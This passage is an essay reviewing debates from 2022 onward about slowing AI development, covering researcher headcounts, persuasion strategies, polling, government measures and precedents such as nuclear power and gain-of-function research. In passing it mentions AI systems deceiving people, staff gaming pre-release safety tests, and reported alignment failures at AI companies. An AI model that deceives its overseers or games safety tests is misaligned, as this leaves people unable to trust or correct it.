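| 300 | 10 | 12 days |
| 3,000 | 10 | A little over a day |

Buying twelve days over a ten-year career may be harder than it sounds. Linch, another EA Forum user, pointed out that only about 300 people worked on alignment, while perhaps 30,000 were trying to advance AI. By that naive count, buying time would be 100 times less efficient than research on average, and only someone 100 times better at buying time than at research should switch.

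Linch's figure and the formula describe the same requirement. Suppose M people contribute equally to advancing AI, and one campaigner persuades k of them to stop for the whole period. AGI then arrives about tk/M years later. By the formula, the campaigner does better than a researcher only if k is greater than M/N. With Linch's numbers, the campaigner has to persuade more than 100 people, which over ten years produces a delay of 12 days. The assumption of equal contributions is crude, so this is only a rough guide to how much work those 12 days might involve.

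Max Clarke thought the number of people at the frontier was more like 30 in alignment and 3,000 in capabilities. The ratio is still 100 to 1, so an average member of the 30 has no better reason to switch. The other 270 people in Linch's count may have a better reason. If their research adds little, which Clarke called a very big "if", they give up little by trying something else, and each would have to influence only about 11 of the 3,000.

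Emrik objected that the number of opponents should not matter, because it lowers the chance of success for both research and delay. Linch replied that companies would happily adopt a cheap alignment method, but that asking people to hold off on building AGI goes against their interests, so it takes more persuasion when more people have a stake in it. Emrik accepted these as fair points, but added that a larger field also offers more people to persuade and makes rules that cover everyone more valuable. Linch's argument is stronger for one-to-one persuasion. However, a company's decision to stop publishing certain research can affect hundreds of people at once, so the 100-to-1 ratio does not apply to someone who can influence that decision.

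The formula also treats every year of delay as equally useful. Akash and the others most wanted a delay just before a dangerous system was deployed, after a test had exposed the problem. A commenter warned that slowing down earlier might use up the more careful companies' lead, leaving them less room to stop at the end. *An AI slowdown is better than a pause*, a more recent LessWrong post, describes growing calls for a pause to let alignment catch up, following publicised alignment failures at OpenAI and Anthropic. The post favours slower progress over a halt, a choice the formula cannot settle because it counts only the length of the delay.

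The multiplier also applies to mistakes. Clarke thought a clumsy attempt could fail to buy time and also make later cooperation with AI researchers harder. An attempt that brought AGI forward by 12 days would cancel as much work as an average researcher does in ten years. RobertM replied that technical research has a similar risk, because efforts that began as alignment work had often advanced capabilities. Emrik later became much less optimistic about buying time but still considered it a high priority to investigate.

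### Who should attempt it

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, expected the world to get a lot worse if more people followed the November advice. He counted buying time among the best uses of his own life, but the idea of a community of 10,000 people all attempting it terrified him. He thought people seeking political influence would be tempted to exaggerate or lie, and that a community which spent most of its time on something like advocacy would "very quickly go insane". He also thought that young people in particular should not spend their first few years convincing others.

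Habryka thought outreach to machine-learning researchers had already done damage, because people had distorted the arguments to fit the format of machine-learning papers and some readers had come away believing that OpenAI's language models were successfully aligned. When a commenter asked why the community couldn't give up a little integrity while the world was at stake and recover it later, one reply was that people who become slightly less honest or clear-headed also care slightly less about those qualities, which makes the next compromise easier. Habryka called his comment a quick rant and offered impressions more than evidence, though in a later review of Grace's essay he reported seeing some of what he had feared.

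In their second post, the three agreed with many of his concerns and asked people to contact them before doing anything risky, but they still wanted more people to consider the work. Clarke had already noticed that relying on such warnings was a weakness because the most careless readers would look at the graphs and skip the caveats.

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, was harsher. He thought anyone whom the post persuaded to switch was probably a poor fit for ambitious attempts to buy time. He thought the post read like "AI governance" and "AI strategy" under a new name, with little effort to learn what people in those fields already knew. He feared that many people would join who understood neither the technical problem nor the strategic one. The three had admitted that they knew less about governance and that some of their ideas might be familiar there. One commenter defended newcomers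 on the grounds that everyone was still confused about governance and that much of the existing writing was political advocacy presented as inquiry, but agreed that ten hours of reading would be worthwhile.

Rohin Shah thought roughly half of the proposals in *Ways to buy time* would do harm if people carried them out badly, which he considered likely. He thought the other half were great, but that people should pursue them by joining safety or governance teams at AI companies, which already did such work and knew what standards were practical.

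Shah had asked at least 19 people to make a case for working on alignment, and only two gave one he did not find clearly flawed. He guessed that about 50 people in the world could do so. People often could not explain why a larger version of InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, would stop doing what users wanted, since the existing version seemed to do so when it was able to. Shah therefore expected mass outreach to spread false beliefs, and expected the most viral demonstration of an alignment failure to be less accurate than others.

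The sample was small and Shah was the only judge, so his worldwide estimate is guesswork, as he acknowledged. One commenter thought they could learn in one to three months to make a case that would satisfy him. Another argued that a general feeling that AI risk is real has value even when people's reasons are poor. Shah agreed that such feelings matter but said they could lead people astray, because people might keep AI away from nuclear weapons and assume they had dealt with the danger. His main claim was that hundreds of people could not usefully do this work, and the commenter who had defended a wider effort largely conceded this.

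### Particular people and particular decisions

Thomas Larsen also debated the plan with John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, in a conversation that Akash moderated and published. Wentworth compared general outreach to selling hospital software through banner advertisements, when the seller should find out who at each hospital decides what to buy and talk to that person. Likewise, he argued, someone who wants an AI company to stop publishing its advances should identify the few employees who control publication and explain the reasoning to them in detail. Wentworth thought 80% of the value lay in finding and reaching the right people. He wasn't sure whether persuading random employees did any good on balance, but he was confident it was a poor use of effort.

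Larsen agreed that decision-makers were better targets but still saw value in reaching ordinary staff, because he believed OpenAI had only about a hundred employees and good ideas would reach the leadership. He imagined an employee who notices during training that a model is rapidly becoming far more intelligent than people, stops the run and takes a graph to the leadership. In this scenario, OpenAI then warns DeepMind, and both companies halt while they work on alignment. Outsiders could not know in advance which decisions such a crisis would require, so Larsen wanted the whole company to be able to make good ones.

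Wentworth thought this would be very difficult because he believed organisations of more than about 100 people are almost never sane, however capable their members. Staff pursue achievements that managers can easily recognise and reward. If a company requires models to pass a safety test before release, employees have a reason to game the test, since getting their models through brings them publicity and perhaps promotion. Larsen worried that the problem would be even worse if several companies relied on the same test. A promise not to publish capabilities advances is easier to enforce, because outsiders can see when a company breaks it. That was also the main thing Larsen wanted OpenAI to do immediately.

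Wentworth ended by warning that persuading people that AI was dangerous could backfire. Elon Musk was one of the first famous people the community convinced, but he decided that the problem was too little public access to AGI and helped to fund OpenAI. Wentworth noted that people disagreed about OpenAI's effects, but said it was a fairly common view that its founding had plausibly done more harm than all the community's other efforts to spread the word had done good. Larsen agreed that raising the alarm could backfire, and preferred to focus on the companies already trying to build AGI.

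## The case for convincing governments and the public first

Larsen and Wentworth disagreed about whom to persuade inside AI companies. Carl Shulman, who had written about AI risk for more than a decade, argued in the comments under Grace's essay that the problem was broader, because hardly anyone with power over AI, in companies or government, believed in the danger. He thought people should produce better evidence before asking anyone to stop. Oliver Habryka replied that much of the public was already afraid. Neither had good data in December 2022, but pollsters have since collected a lot.

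### Evidence before demands

Shulman described what would be possible if most scientists and policymakers thought the risk was high and wanted to make it a huge priority. Governments could spend tens of billions of dollars on interpretability research, as they already did on subsidies for their chip industries. Top AI researchers would apply for safety jobs in huge numbers. Rich people who nominally took the risk seriously, such as Bill Gates and Elon Musk, would act on it.

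In Shulman's experience, policymakers and most AI experts thought the risk too speculative to outweigh the gains from rapid progress. He said that near the end of the Obama administration, the president asked his scientific advisers about Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and concluded that he didn't need to pay attention to it, because the threat was not immediate. He thought public worry would not change this on its own, because officials will put economic growth and national security ahead of a fear that they and their advisers consider confused and politically weak.

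Shulman saw the same problem in the companies. Most of them, and most of their employees, were not convinced of the risk and spent almost nothing on it. A company that won't spend a tiny part of its profits on safety is unlikely to give up the profits altogether. He thought it would be much easier to get companies to let outsiders test their models, or to invest in research that could demonstrate problems more convincingly. He warned that "pretending you have more support than you do" leads to bad advice about what to try.

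Grace guessed that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI companies would produce a decent slowdown, though she admitted she had little evidence. A commenter replied that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had clearly already thought about pausing, and that their actions showed what they had concluded. The commenter added that anyone who won them over would then have to convince Meta, Mistral, Cohere and the next dozen companies hoping to replace OpenAI.

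Shulman's plan therefore relied on demonstrating the threat from AI. One commenter doubted that catching AI systems deceiving people would help much, since a later system might kill everyone by other means. Shulman compared this to seeing no value in stopping a nuclear attack because the enemy might later attack with nanotechnology. He thought that showing sceptics a real threat would help every possible solution, including giving up the technology, far more than controversial speculation would. Another commenter similarly expected many important people to support a slowdown after a clear warning, and wanted to prepare before then.

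This differs from Grace's position mostly in the order of events, since she had also listed demonstrations of risk among the ordinary ways to slow AI. Shulman's order avoids using political capital on a request that is sure to fail, but it depends on a convincing demonstration arriving early enough to act on. It also separates persuasion from demands, although a demand can itself draw attention to the reasons for it. For example, within days of the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, pollsters were asking Americans whether they supported one.

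### Allies with other grievances

One commenter suggested working with campaigners for privacy, inclusion and digital democracy as a quicker route. These campaigners already opposed the direction of AI development, and they did not need to believe in a risk of human extinction to consider ever larger models harmful. The commenter thought working with them might not be much harder than funding safety research of doubtful value.

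Shulman expected these campaigners to pursue their own aims, which would not include limits on large models. A movement that worries about privacy and thinks AI takeover is nonsense will ask for something like the European Union's privacy rules. It has little reason to insist that nobody spend $10 billion instead of $10 million on chips for a model. Such a limit would be very hard to win, and policymakers would not see how it solved a privacy problem. The movement might even discourage measures against a disaster it did not believe in, which Shulman said sometimes happened already.

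The commenter replied that privacy campaigners who took their own claims seriously would push to ban training AI on data that people produce. Shulman answered that a dangerous system could learn from data generated by other AI systems, or from data users had handed over under a website's terms of service. He acknowledged that some leaders of these movements disliked large models, but he thought that campaigns make progress on their main issues and much less on their leaders' secondary goals.

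A commenter who had campaigned for privacy on the early internet said the privacy movement had failed to stop companies and governments from collecting everyone's data, but had done better at limiting what they could legally do with it. Its demands for fairness and transparency had entered European privacy law, Californian legislation and the drafts of the EU's AI Act.

The AI Act offers a partial test of Shulman's prediction. It began as a law about product safety and fundamental rights, and it came into force in August 2024. Under the final text, a general-purpose model counts as a possible "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and its maker must assess and reduce serious dangers. The law had broad support from people with little interest in extinction, yet it ended up singling out the largest models, which is more than Shulman's argument would suggest.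 However, it does not limit how large models can be, so he was right about the measure he discussed.

In a later review of Grace's essay, Habryka described the temptation to ally with people who worried about jobs or copyright and cared little about extinction. He could see how easy it would be to make progress that way. He thought such an alliance was probably a good idea, but found it hard to be in one without mixing up his allies' beliefs with his own.

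### Uber drivers and other witnesses

Habryka thought Shulman was overstating how far policymakers and voters believed that investment in AI was good for the world. He thought nobody knew what either group wanted, and that their attitudes were changing so fast that their past behaviour was a poor guide. He had asked Uber drivers and people on Twitter and various Reddit forums, which he called a terrible sample, and a substantial fraction seemed quite afraid. Some thought change was coming far too quickly, and others were worried about killer robots. People with either worry might support a broad slowdown.

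Shulman agreed that there was some weak sentiment of this kind. But he said that people worried more about climate change and nuclear war, and the world still produced fossil fuels and kept its nuclear arsenals. Someone replied that public opposition to genetically modified food had also been weaker than concern about climate change, yet it had slowed that technology. The commenter suspected that the difference was how established each technology was. Replacing fossil fuels is slow and expensive because the whole economy runs on them, whereas governments could restrict modified crops early at little immediate cost.

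On this account, a weak public preference can stop something new but not something people already depend on. In 2022 AI looked more like genetically modified crops than fossil fuels, since few businesses would have noticed the loss of the most powerful models. Each year of adoption makes it more like fossil fuels and makes restrictions more disruptive, which is a reason not to wait for perfect evidence.

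Andrew Critch, a mathematician who worked part-time at a Berkeley centre for AI safety research, went further than Habryka. He had been saying since about 2017, when he left MIRI, that ordinary people easily understood the danger. He had found that a very simple argument was enough for Uber drivers, random academics and people at social events: things smarter than people can outsmart them and cause trouble. He suspected that the LessWrong community had systematically discounted outsiders' judgement, and so had planned more drastic actions than it would if it expected others to act reasonably.

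Grace had similar stories. A makeup artist at Sephora had given her a long rant about advanced AI, and a driver in Santiago excitedly agreed with her and showed her a copy of *Homo Deus*, Yuval Noah Harari's book on the human future, on his front seat. When her therapist suggested that she might be catastrophising, she explained AI risk and felt it went okay, "though we may need to discuss again". She tentatively guessed that the immovable sceptics were concentrated in intellectual circles near the AI risk community, especially on Twitter. She thought many people assumed that somebody had written modern AI systems line by line, and might worry more if they learned how little the makers understood them.

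These anecdotes come from people who are unusually good at talking about AI, and strangers tend to be polite. Other commenters reported mixed results. One said that more than half the people they talked to at parties in Britain took the risk seriously after one conversation. Another, who had tried mainly with Russians and some other Europeans, had failed with almost everyone, including family and friends.

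A longer reply accepted that the basic argument was easy to grasp but doubted that agreement meant much. The commenter wrote that it is also easy to convince people that aliens regularly visit Earth or that lottery tickets are worth buying, and that many people who agree may not really expect anything to happen. The commenter also argued that people find it easier to see that AI will be important than that it will be dangerous, so a newly convinced person may make matters worse. Like Wentworth, the commenter cited the founding of OpenAI. Habryka, who had the same worry, told Critch that of course outsiders might recognise the danger, but that many of them then started working on AI capabilities.

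A commenter who worked at OpenAI objected that Critch was attacking a view nobody held, since the whole field of AI governance assumed that outsiders could understand the risk and help. Critch answered that he had seen perhaps one or two dozen people at the core of the community call people working on governance "delusional" or treat them that way.

### The argument from dangerous viruses

The pessimists' main evidence was the world's failure to ban gain-of-function research. Earlier in 2022, Critch had criticised plans for a "pivotal act", in which one group would use AGI to stop everyone else from building dangerous AGI. He proposed that a company instead show its surprising new capabilities to influential outsiders, who could then help bring in regulation. John Wentworth asked how exactly this would lead governments to work together to prevent dangerous AI, when the world had not even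 banned gain-of-function research. The question received 139 karma, compared with about 100 for Critch's post.

Steven Byrnes could not explain why governments were still funding gain-of-function research. Anyone on the street can understand why it is dangerous to make viruses worse, he wrote, and an outbreak would threaten politicians as well as everyone else. In his view, the research had no benefits that stood up to scrutiny and, as far as he knew, no politically powerful advocates. The world was just getting over a pandemic that such research had either caused or could have caused. The United States had stopped funding some of this work in 2014 but resumed in 2017. Byrnes decided he should be more cynical about "pretty much everything" until somebody could explain the funding. He asked for a model of government behaviour that accounted for it and still predicted a helpful response to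 AGI.

One commenter argued that states have little reason to fear gain-of-function research because Covid-19, though terrible for people, mostly made states stronger relative to everyone else. AI could threaten states directly, so the commenter expected them to react. It was uncertain whether they would react helpfully, and the commenter saw that as a reason to try to influence them. Another commenter pointed out that Washington had already restricted exports of AI chips to China, a costly measure with no equivalent in virology.

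Others questioned how much anyone could learn from a single case. One commenter said that after 1945 some of the cleverest people alive built explicit models of nuclear strategy and got it wrong, and that the United States would have started a nuclear war if it had followed John von Neumann's advice. Someone else replied that the closest example of successful restraint, in human genetics, came only after the Second World War had made eugenics taboo. Byrnes allowed that the outcome might depend on who was in power, but in that case he wanted to see more cases and an estimate of how often governments behave well.

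The claim that the research had no powerful advocates soon looked doubtful. Medical Xpress' *Virologists call for rational discourse on gain of function research* (2023) reported that more than 150 experts had defended the study of viruses in a commentary published by three journals in January 2023. Virologists also advise the agencies that fund them. Their influence helps explain the puzzle, but it is discouraging for anyone hoping to restrain AI, because AI companies have far more money and many more political allies than virologists do.

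Governments then acted, but slowly. According to the Baker Institute's *Gain-of-Function Research Is Vital to US Innovation*, which opposes a ban, renewed concern after Covid-19 led a US advisory board to recommend tighter restrictions, and officials updated the rules in 2024. The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* says the new framework, released that May, came out of a long and technical dispute between experts. Officials had only begun to implement it when Donald Trump won a second term and prepared to go much further. In May 2025 he signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research until the government wrote a new policy. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson noted in *Biosomething*, an essay for the campaign group Biosafety Now, that the order concerned research that could cause "significant societal consequences".

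Within three years, much of the premise of Wentworth's question no longer held, at least in the United States. The suspension of funding did not ban private work, much less commit the world's governments to an agreement, but it showed that it was wrong to treat continued funding as proof that governments could not respond. The episode doesn't fit Shulman's view perfectly either, because years of careful argument among experts produced a compromise, while the suspension resulted from a change of president. The same president later dismissed the fear of extinction from AI, which suggests that policy on one of these dangerous technologies is a poor guide to policy on the other.

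### What AI researchers believed

Grace's main evidence that experts could be persuaded was a survey her own project, AI Impacts, had run that summer. AI Impacts contacted about 4,300 researchers who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 (17%) responded.

Randomly assigned groups answered different questions. One group of 149 estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5%. Another group of 162 estimated the probability that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and their median answer was 10%. Grace's 5–10% range comes from these two medians. The second outcome is a special case of the first and cannot be more likely, so the higher figure must come from chance or from the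 wording. Machine learning researchers have no special method for estimating such a probability, and the numbers are best read as a sign that many of them took the possibility seriously.

The same survey also supported Shulman's claim that Grace's respondents thought gains much more likely than harms. When participants divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of human-level AI, the median was 10% for "extremely good" and 20% for "on balance good", compared with 10% for "on balance bad" and 5% for "extremely bad". But 48% of them gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and they kept working anyway. A commenter who found this the most striking result recalled Bostrom asking Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, why he continued despite his fears about how governments would use AI. Hinton replied that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

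Opinion had already moved by 2022. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, participants read a short argument that AI might end up with extreme goals contrary to human ones. About 70% thought it described at least a moderately important problem, but only 5% placed it among the most important problems in the field. In 2022, 21% placed it among the most important.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in autumn 2023 with authors from six conferences and journals, and published the results as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. About 15% of those invited took part, 2,778 people in all. The median probability of extinction or a similar disaster was again 5% or 10%, depending on the question. AI Impacts also asked what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make participants most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% preferred slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster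 progress. The experts did not agree on a slowdown, so Shulman was right that a high stated risk did not amount to support for one.

Some individuals changed a lot. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and that month he and many other leading researchers signed a public statement on extinction risk.

### What voters wanted and how much they cared

In the 2022 thread, somebody from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to effective altruism, recommended its polling as an alternative to questioning Uber drivers. A commenter wanted such polls to include the arguments against a policy, because support for an expensive programme often collapses once people hear that it means higher taxes. Pew Research Center had little data on extinction but had been asking Americans how they felt about AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned than excited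 rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in an August 2023 survey of more than 11,000 adults. Habryka was right at the time that opinion was changing rapidly, but the change then stopped, and the figure was 50% in June 2025.

YouGov polled people about a pause immediately after the open letter, and Rethink Priorities did the same within two weeks. In 2025 Gallup, working with a think tank on technology and national security, asked whether Americans wanted safety rules even if they slowed AI development. The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the letter, asked about AI that surpasses people.

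| Poll of US adults | Sample | Question | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YouGov, April 2023 | 20,810 | Support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development? | 69% yes, 13% no |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 2,444 | Support a pause on some AI research? | 51% yes, 25% no |
| Gallup, spring 2025 | 3,128 | Keep rules on safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly? | 80% yes; 9% preferred speed with fewer rules |
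| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 | When should anyone develop superhuman AI? | 64% said not until it is proven safe, or never |

Rethink Priorities attributed the lower support for a pause in its poll partly to more neutral wording. The two polls were taken in the same month and differed by 18 points, so relying on any single number is risky, but supporters outnumbered opponents by at least two to one in both. Groups that campaign on AI have found similar majorities. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, reported in September 2023 that 63% of Americans wanted regulators to actively prevent superintelligent AI. Gallup's question is more informative than most because it mentions a drawback, slower development, though falling behind China or paying more for services might put off more people.

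Politicians cannot tell from public agreement with a proposal whether it will affect anyone's vote. Rethink Priorities estimated that 72% of Americans worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives. Asked to choose the most likely cause of human extinction from a short list, 42% picked nuclear war and 4% picked AI. About 9% thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50. These figures are from early 2023, and concern may well be higher now, but they describe public opinion when governments made their first decisions. Critch was right that most people would accept the idea of dangerous AI, though, as Shulman said, it was a weak concern compared with others.

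Even strong public concern might not have been enough. In another comment, Shulman noted that Covid-19 had not ended the neglect of pandemics. The Biden administration asked Congress to approve a pandemic prevention bill he considered pretty good, and Congress rejected it as a low priority. AI risk had always attracted a lot of media coverage but few people to work on it. He wanted to see whether the attention would lead more than a few hundred people to work on the problem itself, and whether governments would put it ahead of competing goals.

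### What governments did

For about a year, it seemed that governments might be convinced. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report to the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and to share the results of safety tests. A few days later Britain hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration that AI had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain also set up a public body to test advanced models, with an initial £100 million. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the equivalent American body access to their models before release.

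Shulman had expected smaller requests, such as testing, to be easier to win than a halt, and he was right about testing. The speed of the change also partly vindicates Habryka, since few people in 2022 would have predicted that China and the United States would sign such a declaration within a year. But none of these measures limited what a company could build, and £100 million is less than a hundredth of the tens of billions that Shulman had imagined governments spending if they really believed in the danger.

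The American measures proved fragile. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and his administration then treated AI mainly as a contest with China. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks in September 2024. A year later he signed a weaker one that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. In December 2025 Trump signed an order to challenge state AI laws that his administration considered too burdensome.

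In autumn 2026, after publicised alignment failures at OpenAI and Anthropic, Trump's tone changed several times. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, September 2026). Three weeks later he set up an AI task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (October 2026). In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, November 2026).

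This is roughly what Shulman's theory predicts when evidence improves but officials remain only half convinced. The failures gave sceptics more concrete evidence than a philosophical argument, and within weeks Trump, who had dismissed the danger, was discussing how to manage it. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that the "bad elements" of AI needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026). Nobody has yet tested Shulman's larger forecast that governments would take far bigger measures if they fully accepted the risk.

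## Does the world hold back valuable technologies?

No major government had tried to halt AI research by 2022, so Grace argued from what people had done with other technologies. She thought slowing a technology down was commonplace, though she sensed an assumption that it would be "a radical and unheard-of move". She listed about ten fields that she guessed had substantial economic value but were moving far more slowly than they could, because people worried about safety or ethics. They included vaccine trials, nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food, human cloning, recreational drugs and geoengineering (large-scale intervention in the environment to counteract climate change). She concluded that people make real choices about technology, and that the economic forces they act against are "feebler than commonly thought".

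Grace's examples were guesses, partly inspired by GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, and she wasn't sure the weapons on her list belonged there. AI Impacts later studied nuclear power, geoengineering and one type of vaccine trial in more detail. Its findings support her claim that restraint is possible, but leave a lot of doubt about whether it would work for AI.

### Bans, slow uptake and neglect

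A valuable technology can fail to appear because an authority forbids it, because rules and public dislike make it slow or expensive to adopt, or because hardly anyone works on it. Neglect is the least relevant to AI, since a neglected technology has no determined builders to hold back.

Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to develop penicillin into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Grace kept this case of neglect separate from her list of restrained technologies. She used it to show that minor obstacles can delay something very valuable, which undermines the idea that somebody will always rush to build whatever is useful. The example has little bearing on whether anyone could have stopped a company already spending heavily on penicillin.

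A LessWrong commenter made a similar argument, using fusion power, electric cars and space travel as examples, and concluded that stigma, cost and red tape reliably hold back technologies. Someone replied that electric cars had probably needed better batteries, and that the space industry had mostly lost its funding, which would be hard to arrange for AI.

Recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms, is a much closer precedent. In 1974 leading researchers asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments until they understood the dangers better. In February 1975, scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and replaced the moratorium with guidelines that matched precautions to each experiment's estimated risk. The guidelines still ruled out some experiments. Grace suggested that AI companies could agree on similar precautions.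 But the moratorium lasted less than a year, and the researchers who observed it worked in a small field with no products to sell.

Restraint has lasted longer for human cloning and for editing genes that children will inherit. Grace found this notable because such techniques might make a country more competitive, yet countries had barely pursued them and, as far as she knew, had no explicit agreement against them. A 1997 Council of Europe convention does forbid deliberate changes to the genes of descendants, but Britain and Germany never joined it. Otherwise, countries have mostly reached similar positions separately. China imprisoned the scientist He Jiankui after he edited the genes of embryos that became babies. The punishment may have deterred others, though it came after the babies were born.

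### The strep A vaccine

Strep A is a bacterium that causes sore throats and can lead to rheumatic fever, which damages the heart. Grace wrote that the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against it from the 1970s to the 2000s, despite 500,000 deaths a year worldwide. This account simplifies the history.

Between 1965 and 1967, researchers in Boston gave 21 healthy children weekly injections of a partly purified strep A vaccine for 18 to 33 weeks. *Safety of Streptococcus pyogenes Vaccines* notes that all the children had a sibling with a history of rheumatic fever, and that the study had no control group. Two of the children developed rheumatic fever and a third possibly did, though all three had caught strep A first. In the 1970s, other researchers deliberately exposed vaccinated volunteers to strep A. According to *The Streptococcus pyogenes vaccine landscape*,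 they found that vaccination was up to 89% effective and had no serious side effects.

The FDA nevertheless prohibited strep A organisms and their derivatives in bacterial vaccines in 1979. When it withdrew the rule in 2005, it explained in *Revocation of Status of Specific Products; Group A Streptococcus* that it had meant to cover only old, poorly defined mixtures, many of them treatments for conditions such as colds, asthma and arthritis. The expert panel behind the rule had made clear that it was not condemning purified vaccines. But developers believed the rule covered those too, and *An Experimental Group A Streptococcus Vaccine That Reduces Pharyngitis and Tonsillitis* calls it a ban on research with human subjects. Nobody reported a trial for 25 years, according to *The Path to Group A Streptococcus Vaccines*, a World Health Organization roadmap.

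This is good evidence for Grace's claim that obstruction doesn't need discernment, since a prohibition aimed at obsolete products seems to have halted work on new ones because people misunderstood its scope. But the prohibition can't explain the whole delay. Researchers ran only five trials in the two decades to 2023, and a year later there was still no licensed vaccine. *The Thousand Faces of Invasive Group A Streptococcal Infections* attributes this mainly to scientists not having established which immune responses show that a person is protected.

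### Three cases in more detail

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases where someone could expect to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect them. Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher there, published three case studies in March 2023. The table gives the rough estimates from AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*.

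| Technology | Who held it back | Since | Estimated value forgone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear power | Protesters, voters and regulators in some countries | 1964 in the United States, 1987 in Italy, 2011 in Germany | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year |
| Geoengineering | Climate scientists and environmental groups | 1974, when somebody first proposed it | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century |
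| Vaccine trials that infect volunteers | Research ethics boards | 1974 | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives during Covid-19 |

American opponents of nuclear power never won a national ban. Protesters defeated a planned plant at Bodega Bay, near San Francisco, in the early 1960s, and similar local campaigns grew into national organisations. According to Heninger's *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023), the decisive change was that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept tightening its safety rules, sometimes while plants were under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Heninger could not tell whether activists had planned this or whether the regulator had no incentive to get plants built.

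He estimated that, under better regulation, replacing coal with nuclear power for a fifth of American electricity would save $16 billion and prevent about 20,000 early deaths a year. If nuclear power replaced natural gas instead, it would prevent about 2,000 deaths and save almost nothing in direct costs. The financial estimate assumes that regulation caused most of nuclear power's high cost. AIER (2026), a white paper from a free-market think tank, attributes this cost to the technology's complexity as well as government policy. After Congress approved new subsidies in 2005, companies started four reactors, abandoned two, and finished the other two late and far over budget.

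These explanations are hard to separate. Builders usually learn to make a technology more cheaply as they make more of it, so rules that stop construction also stop the learning. In *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, Korzekwa (2023) suggested that this happened to nuclear power from around 1970, and that plants stayed expensive partly because so few people were building them.

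Germany and Italy made more deliberate choices. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, Angela Merkel's government decided to give up nuclear power, and Germany closed its last plants in April 2023. Heninger cites a study by three economists who calculated that closing half of the country's nuclear plants cost $1.6 billion a year in operating expenses and $1.8 billion in climate damage, and caused 1,100 early deaths a year. They valued the waste and accident risk avoided at about $0.2 billion a year. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after Chernobyl, and Italy shut all four of its plants by 1990. 94% of voters rejected a later government's attempt to return to nuclear power.

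France meanwhile kept getting about 70% of its electricity from nuclear plants, under a plan the government had announced in the 1970s without public or parliamentary debate. So nuclear power is a poor example of the convergence that Grace saw among countries with different cultures. Restraint in one country can also be easier for power stations than for AI, because Germany could close its reactors without needing France to do the same, whereas a country that gives up AGI is still exposed to whatever its neighbours build.

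Geoengineering fits her claim about convergence better. Heninger studied one method, spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. He put the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year, about a thousandth of the possible global benefit. No country had tried it, although no treaty clearly forbade it. Most climate scientists opposed it, and their views influenced what governments would fund. Environmental groups also fought individual experiments. In one British project, researchers planned to spray a small amount of water from a tethered balloon, but their funder postponed the test in 2011 because of concerns about public consultation. In March 2023, AI Impacts found that researchers had attempted two outdoor experiments since 2010 and that neither had gone ahead.

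Large countries would not use geoengineering without evidence that it was safe, and opponents blocked the experiments that could have supplied that evidence. But an older taboo against even publishing on the subject had collapsed quickly. Scientists were producing only one or two papers a year until the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen broke the taboo in 2006, and by 2009 they were producing more than 50. In a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, Lazard, Bissett and Dyke (2025) wrote that interest in geoengineering was "ramping up". An AI taboo would start from a much worse position, because thousands of people have already built careers in the field.

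The third study concerns challenge trials, in which researchers give volunteers a vaccine and then deliberately expose them to the disease. A 1974 American law created ethics boards to review medical research, after scandals that included hepatitis experiments on disabled children. The boards slowed challenge trials but did not ban them, and have approved dozens. During the Covid-19 pandemic, 38,000 people in 166 countries volunteered for challenge trials, but researchers ran the first Covid-19 challenge trial only after regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route.

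AI Impacts estimated that challenge trials could have brought vaccines two months sooner, assuming researchers could have finished their preparations by July 2020. But the same study gives eight months as the minimum preparation time, so they would have had to start by November 2019, before anyone had identified the virus. Heninger also considered skipping the preparations by exposing volunteers directly to infected people, but he called that estimate very speculative. The trillions in the table therefore probably overstate what caution cost.

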